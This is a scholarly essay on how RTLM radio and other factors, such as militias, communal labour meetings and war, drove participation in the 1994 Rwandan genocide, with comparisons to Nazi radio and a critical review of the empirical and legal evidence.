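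The militia spillovers are evidence that people influenced one another, but they could have come from either persuasion or coordination. Yanagizawa-Drott says he can't tell whether violence in one village drew in men from the next or word of mouth changed the minds of men who couldn't receive the station. He thinks both may have happened.

Attitude change could also have led to coordination. RTLM might have won over a few militia leaders, who then recruited others and coordinated their actions.

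The evidence on ordinary civilians fits the coordination account less well. If RTLM had made people kill mainly because everyone else was doing so, more civilians should also have taken part in villages near those with good reception. But civilians may have been influenced only by people in their own village, which wouldn't appear as a spillover between villages. Yanagizawa-Drott's results are also consistent with civilians leaving the killing to the militias where militias were strong, which would hide the influence that civilians who did join had on others.

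News that violence would go unpunished may explain the civilian pattern better than hatred or the example of others. A man who learns that he can loot and kill without going to prison responds whether or not his neighbours are listening, so one would expect no jump in civilian violence as more of them listen. He would still be more careful where there were more Tutsi to fight back. This explanation also fits the accounts of prisoners who told Straus about fear and looting. It doesn't explain why such useful news would fail to spread to the next village, but the estimates for individual violence are too imprecise to show that it did fail.

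The clearest cases of coordination are broadcasts that named victims. When an announcer gave a person's name or whereabouts, militiamen who already wanted to kill Tutsi learned where to go, and nobody's attitude had to change. The United Nations tribunal found that militias "acted on the information that was broadcast by RTLM" (quoted in Yanagizawa-Drott). The judges also blamed the station for relentlessly telling militias that the Tutsi were the enemy. The judgment lists only about ten attacks that followed such naming, too few to show how much of RTLM's effect came from this information.

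### Evidence that attitudes changed

The best evidence for attitude change under a violent regime comes from Germany after 1933. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio led to more anti-Semitic letters and deportations in places with a history of anti-Semitism, and fewer in places without that history.

On its own, the increase in denunciations could have happened because people who already hated Jews learned from the radio that the regime would welcome denunciations. The decrease in the more tolerant towns is much harder to explain this way. The regime wanted the same thing in every town, and learning this would give nobody an obvious reason to denounce fewer people. Listeners in the more tolerant towns probably reacted against what the broadcasts said about Jews.

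Expectations about other people could still have affected denunciations. A listener in a tolerant town may have guessed that the same programme disgusted his neighbours and that they would shun an informer. But one person can denounce someone alone, so the number of others who join in should matter less than it does for an attack on a crowded church.

The Croatian study also supports the view that broadcasts change attitudes, because a Serbian station had no power to reward or protect the Croats who heard it. Paluck's trial in Rwanda gives this view less support, because listeners changed their views of how to behave more than their beliefs about violence.

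Broadcasts can therefore change attitudes, and those attitudes can affect what people do. But killing a neighbour is far riskier than voting or writing a letter and, for most people, far more repugnant, so a change of attitude large enough to move votes might not be enough to make people kill. A man would also especially want to know, before killing, that others will join him and that nobody will arrest him.

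### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

A listener who thinks every word of a broadcast is a lie can still learn from it that the people who made it control a transmitter, that nobody has stopped them, and that everyone else can hear them too. Chwe argues that mass ceremonies help to create power in this way. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* gives the example of a president's inauguration. Its content matters less than all the viewers knowing that everyone else is watching, and so knowing that everyone recognises the same president.

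After 6 April 1994, Rwandans had good reason to wonder who was in charge. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music, while RTLM reported the news. Members of the new government, including Prime Minister Jean Kambanda, spoke on RTLM. A Hutu who doubted the stories about Tutsi plots could conclude that the hardliners had won and that opposing them was dangerous. This would help explain why some of the killers Li interviewed recognised that some of RTLM's news was false but still planned their days around its broadcasts.

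Some of the Germans who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 may have reacted similarly.

Such displays depend on real power, which RTLM's armed allies had. But people had little need of a radio to learn who ruled if armed men were already in their village. RTLM should therefore have made the most difference where soldiers and militias had not yet arrived. Researchers could test this if they had a record of when armed groups reached each village.

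### Private and public delivery compared

To tell whether a broadcast changes minds or coordinates action, a researcher would have to give people the same message from the same source, privately to some and publicly to others, and compare what they do. If the message works by changing attitudes, private listeners should respond about as strongly as public ones. If people respond mainly to what they expect of one another, the message should have a large effect only when it is delivered publicly. News about punishment could work in private or in public, provided listeners believe the speaker has the power to protect or harm them.

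Running this experiment with calls for murder would be unethical, but EGAP's *How Media Influence Social Norms* describes a trial in Mexico that used a soap opera discouraging violence against women. In San Bartolomé Quialana, a community of about 2,500 people, a loudspeaker on the town hall broadcast the programme, but steep slopes kept the sound from part of the community. In that part, randomly chosen households were invited to listen to the programme on CD in private, without knowing that others were listening. Some households within reach of the loudspeaker were invited to hear it together at a meeting.

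A survey of 340 people found that those within reach of the loudspeaker had become less accepting of violence against women, and thought their neighbours had too. The CD had no detectable effect. People did not always need to meet face to face for the broadcast to have this effect, so knowing that it was public may have been enough.

This is the most direct evidence that delivering a message publicly can matter more than what it says, but it comes from one small community. The slopes determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so the two areas may have differed in ways the researcher didn't measure. People may also adjust their answers about acceptable behaviour to match what they think others will say, and answering such questions is very different from deciding to kill or to refuse.

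No comparable data exist for Rwanda. Researchers would need to know whether men listened alone or in groups, whether they knew who else was listening, and what they did afterwards. Yanagizawa-Drott's coverage figures can't show this, because a village with many solitary listeners looks the same in them as one where everyone gathered around a few radios.

The answer matters for any persuader who speaks to people one at a time. If RTLM mainly changed attitudes, enough private conversations could have led as many people to kill, and a persuader who adapted to each listener might have led more to do so. If it mainly coordinated people, private conversations would usually do much less, because a listener can't tell who else has heard the same thing. If it mainly told people about punishment, a private message could replace it only if it came from someone backed by armed men.

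Private persuasion could still start mass violence in some circumstances. In the crowd where Granovetter's riot stops at one person, convincing one man to join after seeing one rioter instead of two would lead all 100 people to riot. But the persuader would have to find the right man, and people's thresholds are hard to know in advance.

He could also tell each man in private that 40 others had agreed to attack. If they all believed him, the effect would be the same as that of a public announcement. They would have less reason to believe him, because they couldn't hear him telling the others. But neighbours talk to each other, and once they learned he had told them all the same thing, they could begin to count on one another.

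## What did the propaganda say, and did the wording matter?

RTLM's announcers let listeners know that others were attacking and gave them reasons to attack, most of which appealed to fear. Nobody has measured whether those reasons drew more people into the killing than a plain government order would have. Most evidence on the effect of particular words comes from experiments in which participants harmed no one.

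### Fear, duty and code

People often cite RTLM's word for Tutsi, *inyenzi*, as an example of dehumanising language, because it means cockroaches. It also had a military meaning, since Rwandans in the 1960s had used it for Tutsi guerrillas who raided the country from abroad. Announcers also called Tutsi in general *inkotanyi*, a nickname for RPF soldiers. With both words, they invited listeners to see unarmed neighbours as part of an invading army.

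The station linked this enemy to the past. Li explains that Rwanda's governments had long presented the Hutu revolution of 1959 as the end of Tutsi domination. RTLM warned that the RPF was about to undo the revolution. Its Belgian announcer, Georges Ruggiu, recalled that the managers had told him to make such comparisons with the past. In January 1994 another announcer, Kantano Habimana, told Hutu that what they had fought for in 1959 "is being taken away". An elderly Tutsi told Li that talk of the monarchy returning made people's "heads hot".

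Accusation in a mirror is a more calculated appeal to fear, in which a propagandist accuses the intended victims of planning what his own side intends to do to them. In Human Rights Watch's *Leave None to Tell the Story*, the historian Alison Des Forges traced the phrase to a mimeographed note from Butare, in southern Rwanda. Its unknown author summarised a French book on advertising and propaganda, and claimed to draw on Lenin and Goebbels. He recommended this tactic, along with staging events to make propaganda believable. Des Forges had no proof that Rwanda's propagandists had read the note, but they regularly used both methods.

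The accusation makes killing look like self-defence. Someone who would never attack a neighbour out of hatred or greed might still attack if he thought the neighbour was about to kill him. Radio Rwanda broadcast a false warning of this kind before the Bugesera massacre in 1992.

RTLM also called killing "work". Before the genocide, the government had required nearly everyone to do communal labour each week. Announcers compared roadblocks, patrols and house searches to this labour, called machetes "tools", and sometimes described the campaign as civil defence. Listeners could easily understand the code, but it made killing sound like a familiar duty that local officials organised and enforced. Listeners could therefore tell what the authorities expected of them.

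Announcers gave contradictory messages, describing Tutsi as both a mortal danger to the majority and too few to win. In May 1994 Habimana said that the enemy came from a tiny minority and was committing suicide by fighting the majority. Li thinks such remarks promised Hutu listeners victory and relieved them of blame. Like the assurances that killers would go unpunished, they would also have made an attack seem less risky. Broadcasts that named victims did not depend on this kind of persuasion.

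### Which messages were most common?

In 2007 Mary Kimani published a systematic count of what RTLM broadcast, which Richards, Baele and Coan believe was the first (*Studying “Radio Machete”*, 2019). She classified 72 transcripts and found that the most common inflammatory statements were reports of RPF atrocities and allegations of Tutsi conspiracies. The RPF did kill civilians in 1994, so some of the atrocity reports may have had a basis in fact.

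Kimani's count supports the view that RTLM relied more on fear than on open calls to kill, but she counted only the surviving transcripts she could read, which were in English and French. Richards and colleagues searched three online archives and found 617 different transcripts from RTLM and Radio Rwanda. Of these, 365 are in Kinyarwanda, the language of most broadcasts, and the researchers could find no translation for 223 of those.

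The translated transcripts are also a poor sample of ordinary programmes. Some contain only excerpts that lawyers submitted as evidence of incitement, and some translators left out passages they considered unimportant, so any estimate of how much of RTLM's airtime was inflammatory is likely to be too high. Kimani's ranking is less affected, because lawyers looking for incitement would have favoured direct calls to kill, yet reports of atrocities still ranked first.

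Changes over time are harder to measure. One archive names 18 translators for its English and French transcripts. Some worked only on tapes from before the genocide and others only on those from its last weeks, so a word may seem to become more common just because the later tapes had translators who preferred it. Counts of *inyenzi* are more reliable, because most translators left the word in Kinyarwanda. But its meaning shifted during the period, and a count can't show whether an announcer meant soldiers or all Tutsi.

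### Does dehumanisation make people kill?

Many psychologists and historians think that people normally find it hard to harm another human being, and that dehumanisation, perceiving people as less than human, makes atrocities possible by removing this moral restraint. On this view, a propagandist can remove it by making the victims seem like insects.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that this is true only of some violence. Someone who harms others for gain may find it easier if he ignores their thoughts and suffering. But someone who wants to punish others needs to see them as human, because only a human can deserve punishment and understand it. Rai and colleagues tested this in five online experiments with American participants.

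| Participants and task | Measure | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 people judged violent practices, such as sweatshop labour or executing murderers | Correlation between victims' perceived humanity and approval | −0.39 | −0.01 |
| 101 people judged drone strikes that killed civilians or terrorists | Same correlation | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| 363 people considered breaking a stranger's thumb | Willingness, from 1 to 7, if the text gave little or much human detail | 4.64 or 3.90 | 4.04 or 4.13 |
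| 352 people imagined a stranger | Perceived humanity, from 1 to 5, if they did or didn't imagine pricking his finger | 3.91 or 4.46 | 3.98 or 3.78 |
| 362 people imagined a sleeping stranger | Same measure | 2.99 or 2.85 | 3.60 or 2.98 |

The thumb experiment is the most relevant to propaganda, because it is the only one that varied how the text described the victim. Participants imagined breaking a man's thumb, either for 2 million dollars or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Removing human detail from the description made them more willing to do it for money, but not as punishment. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level (P = 0.086), so the experiment is only weak evidence that dehumanisation affects the two kinds of violence differently.

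The text also didn't call anyone a cockroach. In the "dehumanised" version the victim was "a man", while in the other he was John, who was ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. Rai and colleagues define dehumanisation narrowly, as failing to recognise that someone has a mind, because animal names also express contempt and the two effects are hard to separate. Fincher and colleagues objected that this leaves out broader kinds of dehumanisation that might contribute to moral violence. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) defend the narrow definition as a strength. It makes their result clearer, but it also means they didn't test the language RTLM used.

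The distinction between gain and punishment is also hard to apply to Rwanda. A man who killed for his neighbour's land was seeking gain, and one who killed to avenge the president was punishing, but RTLM's main argument was self-defence, which fits neither category well. A frightened man may not want his neighbour to suffer but still feel morally obliged to kill him to protect his own family.

Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy for the victims, with less effect on Nazi officials' hatred. If so, the harm from dehumanising propaganda would mostly be that other people failed to object or help, and researchers who study only killers could miss it.

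### Nazi descriptions of Jewish minds

In *Dehumanization and mass violence* (2022), Landry, Orr and Mere tested whether Nazi propaganda increasingly denied that Jews had minds. They took passages about Jews from 140 translated texts, 57,011 words in all, published between November 1927 and April 1945. They counted words for agency, such as "plan" and "think", and words for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy".

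Landry and colleagues found that words for experience became less common in Nazi propaganda in the years before July 1941, when they date the start of the Holocaust. The decline was about 0.004 percentage points a month, or a total of six or seven words in every thousand over the whole period. Words for agency showed no clear trend before that date, then rose by about half a percentage point. The researchers read the decline as support for the theory that dehumanisation weakens moral concern. They think the later rise may reflect demonisation, in which propagandists portrayed Jews as cunning and evil.

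Both results rest on little data. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and 81 percent of the months before July 1941 are missing. The method also doesn't identify whose feelings a word describes, so "hurt" would count as a word for experience even in a sentence claiming that Jews hurt Germans. Even a reliable decline would show only how propagandists wrote as persecution grew worse. The decline could have helped cause the murders, or resulted from a policy the regime was already pursuing.

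*Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (2025) summarises the work of the sociologist Aliza Luft, who argues that dehumanising language sometimes follows violence. Such language can relieve killers' guilt and help make continued killing seem normal. In a much milder case, Rai and colleagues found that people who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for ten dollars rated him as less human. Killers who call their victims cockroaches in an interview may therefore have adopted that view after they began to kill.

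### Vermin or threat?

Animal names can also increase hostility without making anyone doubt that the victims are human. In the first of two studies in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023), 208 British participants read critical comments about two invented political parties. Seven of the ten comments about one party included an animal name such as "rats" or "cockroaches". The comments about the other party were similar but had no animal names.

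Participants were more willing to support measures against the party with the animal names, such as cutting its funding or signing a petition to dissolve it. They didn't think its members had fewer uniquely human traits, but they found them less likeable, and that explained the support for harm. The second study gave the same pattern for uniquely human emotions. Since some uniquely human traits are bad, such as being corrupt or controlling, a reader could think worse of the party without thinking its members less human.

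These studies tested animal names more directly than Rai and colleagues did, and they suggest that such names can do harm just by making people dislike a group more. But participants had no history with the invented parties and no reason to fear them, and dissolving a party is much less extreme than killing its members.

Rhiannon Neilsen argued in 2015 that portraying a group as a lethal threat, which she calls "toxification", is a better warning sign of genocide than dehumanisation. Societies have denied the humanity of slaves and colonised peoples without trying to exterminate them. Dehumanisation may make killing seem permissible, but someone who believes a group will destroy their own people if it survives has a reason to think killing is necessary.

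Her distinction fits RTLM's reliance on atrocity stories and alleged conspiracies, though the two kinds of message are often hard to separate. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* cites Tipler and Ruscher, who argue that vermin metaphors are powerful because they portray people as both dangerous and mindless. *Inyenzi* did this too, since it had been a name for armed raiders.

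A good warning sign must also be rare where no genocide follows, but governments at war routinely describe the enemy as a mortal danger. Portraying civilians, including children and old people, as part of that danger is probably a more specific sign. Researchers could test this by comparing propaganda from countries that had genocides with propaganda from similar conflicts where none occurred. Studying only Rwanda and Nazi Germany can't show how often the same language is used without a genocide following.

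### What the Media Case decided

The trial of RTLM's founders, the Media Case, examined the wording of broadcasts in detail. In 2003 the court convicted RTLM's Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and the newspaper editor Hassan Ngeze, of genocide, conspiracy, and direct and public incitement to commit genocide.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 makes direct and public incitement to genocide a separate crime. Incitement is public if it is made in a public place or through the mass media. It is direct if the speaker urges people to commit genocide, rather than vaguely suggesting it or expressing hatred. In its first genocide judgment, in 1998, the Rwanda tribunal held that judges should consider how an audience would understand the words in its own language and culture. A coded call to "work" can therefore be direct if listeners know that it means killing. The speaker must also intend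 genocide.

Speech can be racist or worsen ethnic tension without being incitement. The International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook includes part of the judgment on a broadcast in which Barayagwiza recalled that Hutu had neglected their own gardens to work for Tutsi. Des Forges, who testified for the prosecution, saw nothing wrong with ethnic pride in itself, but said such statements could raise tensions at a time when extremists were defining Hutu power against a minority. The judges decided that the broadcast was a discussion of ethnic identity and did not amount to incitement.

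The crime of incitement is complete once the speaker makes the call, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone acted on it. The law works this way so that it can apply before anyone is killed. A conviction therefore establishes what someone said and intended, but not how many people the speech led to kill.

Other charges do require a link to actual crimes. To convict someone of instigating genocide, judges must find that his words contributed substantially to killings. In November 2007, the appeal judges found no proof that RTLM's broadcasts before 6 April 1994 had done so, and noted that other causes become more likely the more time passes between a broadcast and a death. They also found that those broadcasts had stirred up ethnic hatred but had not been proven to call directly for genocide, as some later ones did.

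The appeal judges reversed many of the convictions, including all those for conspiracy. They upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement only because he had failed to prevent or punish what RTLM's staff broadcast after 6 April, and they reduced his life sentence to 30 years.

Their doubts about the early broadcasts don't conflict with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which includes any influence from those months. Months of hostile programmes might have added thousands of participants even if no one could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the programmes led to a particular murder. Even proof that a broadcast contributed to a killing wouldn't show how much effect it had, because the killing might have happened without it. Straus makes a similar distinction when he says that the journalists who incited violence deserve punishment, even though he doubts most claims about how much influence they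 had.

### From words to effects

Transcripts record what announcers said and which themes they repeated, and they are good evidence of intent, but they can't show which messages mattered most to listeners. For example, RTLM might have broadcast a hundred atrocity stories that changed nobody's behaviour and one announcement that sent a militia to a church.

Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages by radio reception, but everyone within range could hear the same programmes. His estimate therefore covers the effect of the whole station, including its music, news and threats. It doesn't separate the effects of fear, contempt and promises of impunity.

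Comparing RTLM with Radio Rwanda, the state station, doesn't settle whether the wording mattered, because researchers disagree about how much the stations' content differed. Yanagizawa-Drott considers Radio Rwanda far less extreme and finds no significant effect of its broadcasts. But Richards and colleagues write that its more moderate staff gradually left, and that by the start of the genocide the two stations were broadcasting similarly extremist content. If they are right, either the wording mattered less than RTLM's popularity and style, or Radio Rwanda had an effect that the data are too imprecise to detect. Many villages outside RTLM's range would also have heard similar propaganda on Radio Rwanda, so Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of RTLM's effect would measure only what RTLM added.

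A better test would check whether violence rose more in places with reception after a day of atrocity stories than after a day of animal names or direct orders. The surviving record makes this difficult. The transcripts McDoom used for a 2012 study contain more than 400,000 words but cover only 55 of the 361 days RTLM was on the air. The 147 RTLM transcripts for which Richards and colleagues found no translation might fill some of the gaps.

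## Does lethal propaganda need an information monopoly, and what else does it need?

RTLM never had an information monopoly, in which one source controls most of the news a population receives. Radio Rwanda reached far more of the country, and the RPF ran a rebel station, Radio Muhabura. Straus notes that Rwandans could also pick up the BBC and Voice of America. Yanagizawa-Drott puts the number of independent newspapers across the political spectrum at 30 to 60.

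Most people had less choice than this suggests, because few newspapers reached the countryside and most Rwandans relied on radio for news. There are no data on how many of them listened to foreign stations or understood their languages. After 6 April 1994 the extremists also controlled the government that ran Radio Rwanda, so both national stations broadcast only their side of the war.

### Ownership, trust and force

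The Nazi government came much closer to a monopoly, because it controlled every German station and prosecuted people who listened to foreign ones. But its propaganda backfired in some towns, so controlling the radio didn't guarantee influence.

RTLM's advantage was that listeners trusted it. Radio Rwanda had told them little about the war with the RPF, and Yanagizawa-Drott reports that they were suspicious of that station. A trusted station can keep its influence even when others contradict it. If RTLM claimed that Tutsi in the next village were hiding weapons and the RPF's station, Radio Muhabura, denied it, the denial would hardly reassure a Hutu listener, because he would expect the enemy to deny it.

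Force can remove rivals whom listeners might have believed instead of the propagandists. *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (Rogall, 2015) describes how the Presidential Guard targeted moderate politicians, journalists and civil rights activists in Kigali on the night of the president's death. The moderate prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, was one of the first to die. The BBC could still report the killings, but it could not protect villagers who refused to join in. A moderate mayor with loyal police might have protected them.

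Studies from other countries suggest that propaganda can change attitudes without a monopoly. Croats who heard Serbian radio and Ukrainians who watched Russian television could also turn to their own countries' media. But those studies measured votes and opinions, and a second source of news may matter more to someone deciding whether to kill. No published study appears to have tested whether RTLM had less effect in parts of Rwanda where people could hear rival stations clearly. RTLM's weaker effect on better-educated populations might mean newspapers offered some protection.

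### Did media freedom make things worse?

RTLM went on the air while Rwanda's one-party system was opening up. Straus says the usual account of the station has led people to worry about private media in countries moving towards democracy. Snyder and Ballentine (1996) argued in *Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas* that sudden media freedom can favour nationalist propaganda, which is a general reason for such worries.

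An online summary of Snyder's later book, *From Voting to Violence*, explains the reasoning. Leaders in a new democracy need popular support but don't want the public to control them, and nationalism lets them claim to rule in the people's name without giving the public that control. By this stage the state has lost its monopoly on news, but these leaders still have a great deal of influence over the media. Snyder thinks such a partial monopoly may be more dangerous than a complete one, because people discount what they hear from media that the state obviously runs. The audience may also be divided, with each group mostly hearing its own side.

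RTLM fits this description well, because hardliners in and around the government ran it but it looked private.

However, RTLM depended at least as much on hidden state support, such as the use of Radio Rwanda's frequencies, as on media freedom. Radio Rwanda had no private competitor when it broadcast the false warning before the Bugesera massacre. Political competition later made Radio Rwanda less partisan and drove the hardliners to set up RTLM.

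Germany is also a difficult case for the argument. The Nazis became the largest party even though most public media opposed them, and after they took full control of radio, it encouraged denunciations of Jews. A partial monopoly may help nationalists win an audience, but a complete one can also do harm.

Cross-country data don't settle the question. Since the Second World War, large-scale civil violence has been much less likely in countries with dense mass media. One explanation is that mass media help a government spread its message, which makes it harder for armed opponents to find support. That would prevent some of the wars in which genocides usually take place. But the same media would help a government that wanted to turn the public against a minority. Fewer rebellions don't show that such governments kill fewer people.

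### Armed groups sent out by road

Rwanda's extremists had soldiers and militiamen to organise the killing. In January 1994 an informant told Dallaire, the United Nations commander, that 1,700 men had trained in camps outside Kigali. The informant said his own men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. When the genocide began, its planners sent about 50,000 soldiers and militiamen across the country from Kigali and other large towns.

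Rogall estimated how many civilians the militiamen drew into the violence. Simply comparing villages with many and few militiamen could overstate or understate their effect. An energetic local leader might have increased both militia and civilian violence, or the planners might have sent more men to places where civilians were reluctant.

He therefore used rainfall, because the militias drove along a few good main roads and then along dirt tracks, which were hard to use in heavy rain. Rain between a village and the main road should have kept militiamen away, especially if the track was long. He controls for the track's length, its usual rainfall at that time of year, and rain in the village itself. This leaves the effect of unusually wet or dry tracks during the genocide.

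A 1 percent increase in the number of militiamen raised the number of civilian participants by about 1.3 percent. Since the courts prosecuted about 5.6 civilians for every member of an armed group, each additional militiaman drew in about 5.6 × 1.3, or 7.3, civilians. The published article's abstract, included in Rogall's *Data and Code* (2021), gives the same number.

He also repeated the analysis with rainfall from each year between 1983 and 2014. If the result came from some permanent feature of remote, rainy villages, rain in other years should predict the 1994 violence just as well. Only one of the 32 years showed a stronger link between rain and low civilian violence than 1994. Chance would put 1994 in the top two about one time in sixteen, so this supports his result but doesn't prove it.

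A more serious objection is that rain may have kept away officials as well as militiamen. Rogall argues that civilians hardly travelled, because the government had imposed a curfew and most killers attacked their neighbours. But officials used the same roads as the militias. In Maraba, the killing began the day after the new president visited. If rain also delayed officials who came to order the killing, Rogall would attribute some of the officials' influence to the militias.

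His estimate for the whole country is less certain than the effect he finds in villages. If 50,000 militiamen drew in an average of 7.3 civilians each, that would make 365,000 civilians, or 415,000 people including the militiamen. This is over 80 percent of everyone the courts prosecuted. *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that the militiamen were responsible for over 80 percent of Tutsi deaths, but a figure for deaths also requires assumptions about how many people each participant killed. The calculation also assumes that local leaders could not have organised the violence without outside help.

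This result doesn't contradict Yanagizawa-Drott's finding that RTLM accounts for about a tenth of participation, because the same person's involvement can depend on both the radio and a militia. If a man joined a militia because of RTLM and then recruited seven neighbours, all seven might have stayed at home if either the broadcasts or the militia had been absent. They would then count towards both shares, which is why the shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

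### Could radio have replaced the militias?

Rogall tested whether militiamen mattered less where more Hutu owned radios, as they should have if they mostly brought news and instructions that radio owners already had. He found no such difference, and concludes that the planners could not have made up for a shortage of militiamen with more propaganda.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The estimated difference is 0.716, with a standard error of 0.844, so the 95 percent range runs from about −0.9 to 2.4. The average effect is 1.3, so a difference near the bottom of that range would mean that radio ownership made militiamen much less important. He also measured radio ownership rather than RTLM reception. His finding that the militiamen's presence mattered is much better supported than his claim that radio could not replace it.

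Rogall then asked whether militiamen forced civilians to take part or gave orders that most civilians followed. If civilians resisted, the first few militiamen would achieve little, and each additional one would add more than the one before. If civilians cooperated, the first few would make the most difference. Rogall found the second pattern in most villages. He quotes a perpetrator who said, "Whenever a leader gives you a command, you do it."

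About 9 percent of villages showed the pattern Rogall expected from resistance, and they were in communes where marriages between Hutu and Tutsi were especially common. In one of these communes, Huye, Hutu and Tutsi together fought off attackers from outside. Rogall warns that there are few such villages. He also has no data on people who took part unwillingly because they were afraid to resist, so villages that look cooperative may have contained many such people.

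Germany and its allies also relied on local forces outside Germany. Rogall compares Rwanda with Lithuania in the 1940s, where the Germans organised the murder of Jews but local civilians and militias carried out most of it. Governments have used militias in other genocides too, and *The Role of State-Sponsored Militias in Genocide* (Ahram, 2014) examines this collaboration.

### Saturday meetings

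Rwanda's government also reached people through *umuganda*, the compulsory communal labour that RTLM's announcers alluded to when they called killing "work". Belgian colonial rulers had used an older custom of communal labour to organise forced work, and the government revived it in 1974. On Saturdays, local leaders supervised people as they dug ditches against soil erosion or repaired roads. Before or after the work, people attended meetings that promoted the ruling party and, by the early 1990s, carried openly political messages.

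In *Preparing for genocide*, Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2020) tested whether these meetings increased participation in the genocide. They had no attendance records, so they counted Saturdays with heavy rain between October 1990 and March 1994, because leaders would probably have cancelled the work on those days. About four more rainy Saturdays (one standard deviation) lowered civilian violence by 17 percent.

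*Preparing for Genocide* (2016), a presentation of an earlier version, compares the effect of rain on Saturdays with its effect on other days. Each additional rainy Saturday lowered the share of Hutu who took part by 0.32 percentage points, from an average of 7.7 percent. Rain on the other six days made no detectable difference. If rain had reduced violence by improving harvests, for example, the day of the week should not have mattered.

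Other Saturday activities, such as going to market, could also explain the result, but the political pattern makes this less likely. In an earlier working paper by Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2015), the reduction appears only in areas run by parties that favoured the Hutu. Where opposition parties governed, cancelled meetings may have increased violence, which suggests that their leaders used the meetings to reduce hatred. This reversal is supported only by suggestive evidence, but it resembles the German result that the same radio network hurt the Nazis under one government and helped them under the next.

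The rainfall data are a weakness of both Rwandan weather studies. Bonnier and colleagues' data come in squares of about 11 by 11 kilometres, each covering the area of eight or nine average villages. Neighbouring villages therefore had almost the same recorded rain, which again leaves fewer independent cases than villages. The researchers report that their result holds when they allow for this similarity. Rogall also co-wrote the study of Saturday meetings, and both studies use the gacaca records, so an error in those records could affect both.

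If the estimate is right, meetings influenced civilians at least as much as RTLM did, since one standard deviation more RTLM coverage raised individual violence by only 10 to 11 percent. Unlike radio, meetings were compulsory, and they let leaders see who was missing and everyone see who else had come. They also gave local leaders practice in calling people out to work together.

No equivalent of *umuganda* explains the German results. According to NCID, a development research centre at the University of Navarra, Bonnier compared *umuganda* to the social clubs that helped the Nazi Party recruit members after the First World War. Those clubs were voluntary, so the comparison supports the broader idea that existing groups make mobilisation easier, but it provides little evidence about compulsory labour.

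### War and state backing

*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff, 2003) compared 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the authorities went on to commit genocide or "politicide", the mass murder of a group defined by its politics. Almost all genocides in the fifty years before the study took place during or soon after such upheavals. War or collapse therefore seems nearly necessary for genocide, but it is far from sufficient, because the other 91 cases did not lead to mass murder.

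She identified six factors that helped distinguish the two groups. A blog summary, *journal report* (2006), lists them as political upheaval, an earlier genocide, an elite with an exclusionary ideology, autocratic rule, leaders from an ethnic minority, and little trade with other countries. Rwanda met several of these conditions. Its history of mass killing included a campaign in 1963 and 1964, three decades before RTLM existed, that killed 12,000 to 20,000 people. But its leaders came from the Hutu majority, so minority rule can't be necessary.

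With these factors, Harff classified 74 percent of the cases correctly. Predicting "no genocide" every time would have been right in 72 percent of the cases, but would have missed all 35 genocides and politicides. In *New Lessons Learned?*, Hazlett (2011) found that Harff's model doesn't give a usable forecast without adjustments, and questioned two of its factors, earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the elite.

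The 2016 study *Why Genocide Occurs* gives the elite's ethnicity more weight than Hazlett does. It compared 139 cases with and without genocide and found two combinations of conditions that were enough to produce genocide. Both include an autocratic government and an elite whose ethnicity is politically important, along with either an exclusionary ideology or political upheaval. The disagreement shows how much such findings depend on the method.

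None of Harff's six factors concerns the media, but she treats hate propaganda by elites as one of the signs that they intend to destroy a group. Her data can't test whether state backing is necessary, because she counts only killings that a state or a rival authority directed or tolerated. Large-scale killing can happen without the state's help, as it did in attacks on the Aché people in Paraguay and on Igbo living in northern Nigeria. She excluded these cases because private groups carried out the attacks without government complicity.

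Most evidence that state backing made propaganda more effective is indirect. Killers in Rwanda spoke of looting without fear of punishment, and fighters in central Africa responded to broadcasts backed by a real amnesty. But backing from the national government did not produce killing everywhere. Straus mentions that no genocidal violence took place in Giti, a commune under the government's control.

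The war also made RTLM's claims easier to believe, because an RPF army really was advancing. Straus argues that its advance undermined moderates who called for peace. Outside the dead president's strongholds, moderates tried to prevent violence and lost control only after the hardliners gained ground. Researchers can't measure how much the war mattered by comparing villages, since all of them went through it.

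In Germany, radio increased votes for the Nazis and denunciations of Jews before the war began, so those effects did not require war. The mass murder, however, took place during the war.

### Hostility before the broadcasts

The ethnic division that RTLM exploited existed long before the station did. Belgian officials had recorded everyone's ethnicity in a register and reserved administrative posts and higher education for Tutsi. Straus counts this long history of ethnic classification among the main causes of the genocide.

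But the genocide did not require a recent history of local violence. It reached nearly all of Rwanda's communes, although the data in Bonnier and colleagues' 2016 presentation record earlier attacks on Tutsi in only 15 percent of them. Local hostility may have affected how quickly people joined in, and mixed families seem to have led some communities to resist. The evidence that local attitudes mattered is clearer in Germany, where Nazi radio had opposite effects in places with and without a history of anti-Semitism.

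### Necessary or only aggravating?

A condition is necessary if propaganda can't contribute to mass killing without it, and aggravating if it only makes the effect larger. Rwanda and Germany can show that a condition isn't necessary. Low literacy isn't, for instance, because Germany had a literate population. But the two cases can't establish that a condition is necessary, because researchers chose them knowing that both ended in genocide. Both countries had popular radio stations, and so did many countries where no genocide followed.

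| Condition | Rwanda in 1994 | Nazi Germany | Evidence that it mattered | Probable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source controls most news | Partly, after 6 April | Yes, for radio | Weak | Aggravating |
| Listeners trust the source | Yes | Varied by place | Moderate, mostly indirect | Possibly necessary for changing attitudes, less so for threats |
| Force silences rivals | Yes | Yes | Weak, nobody has measured it | Unclear |
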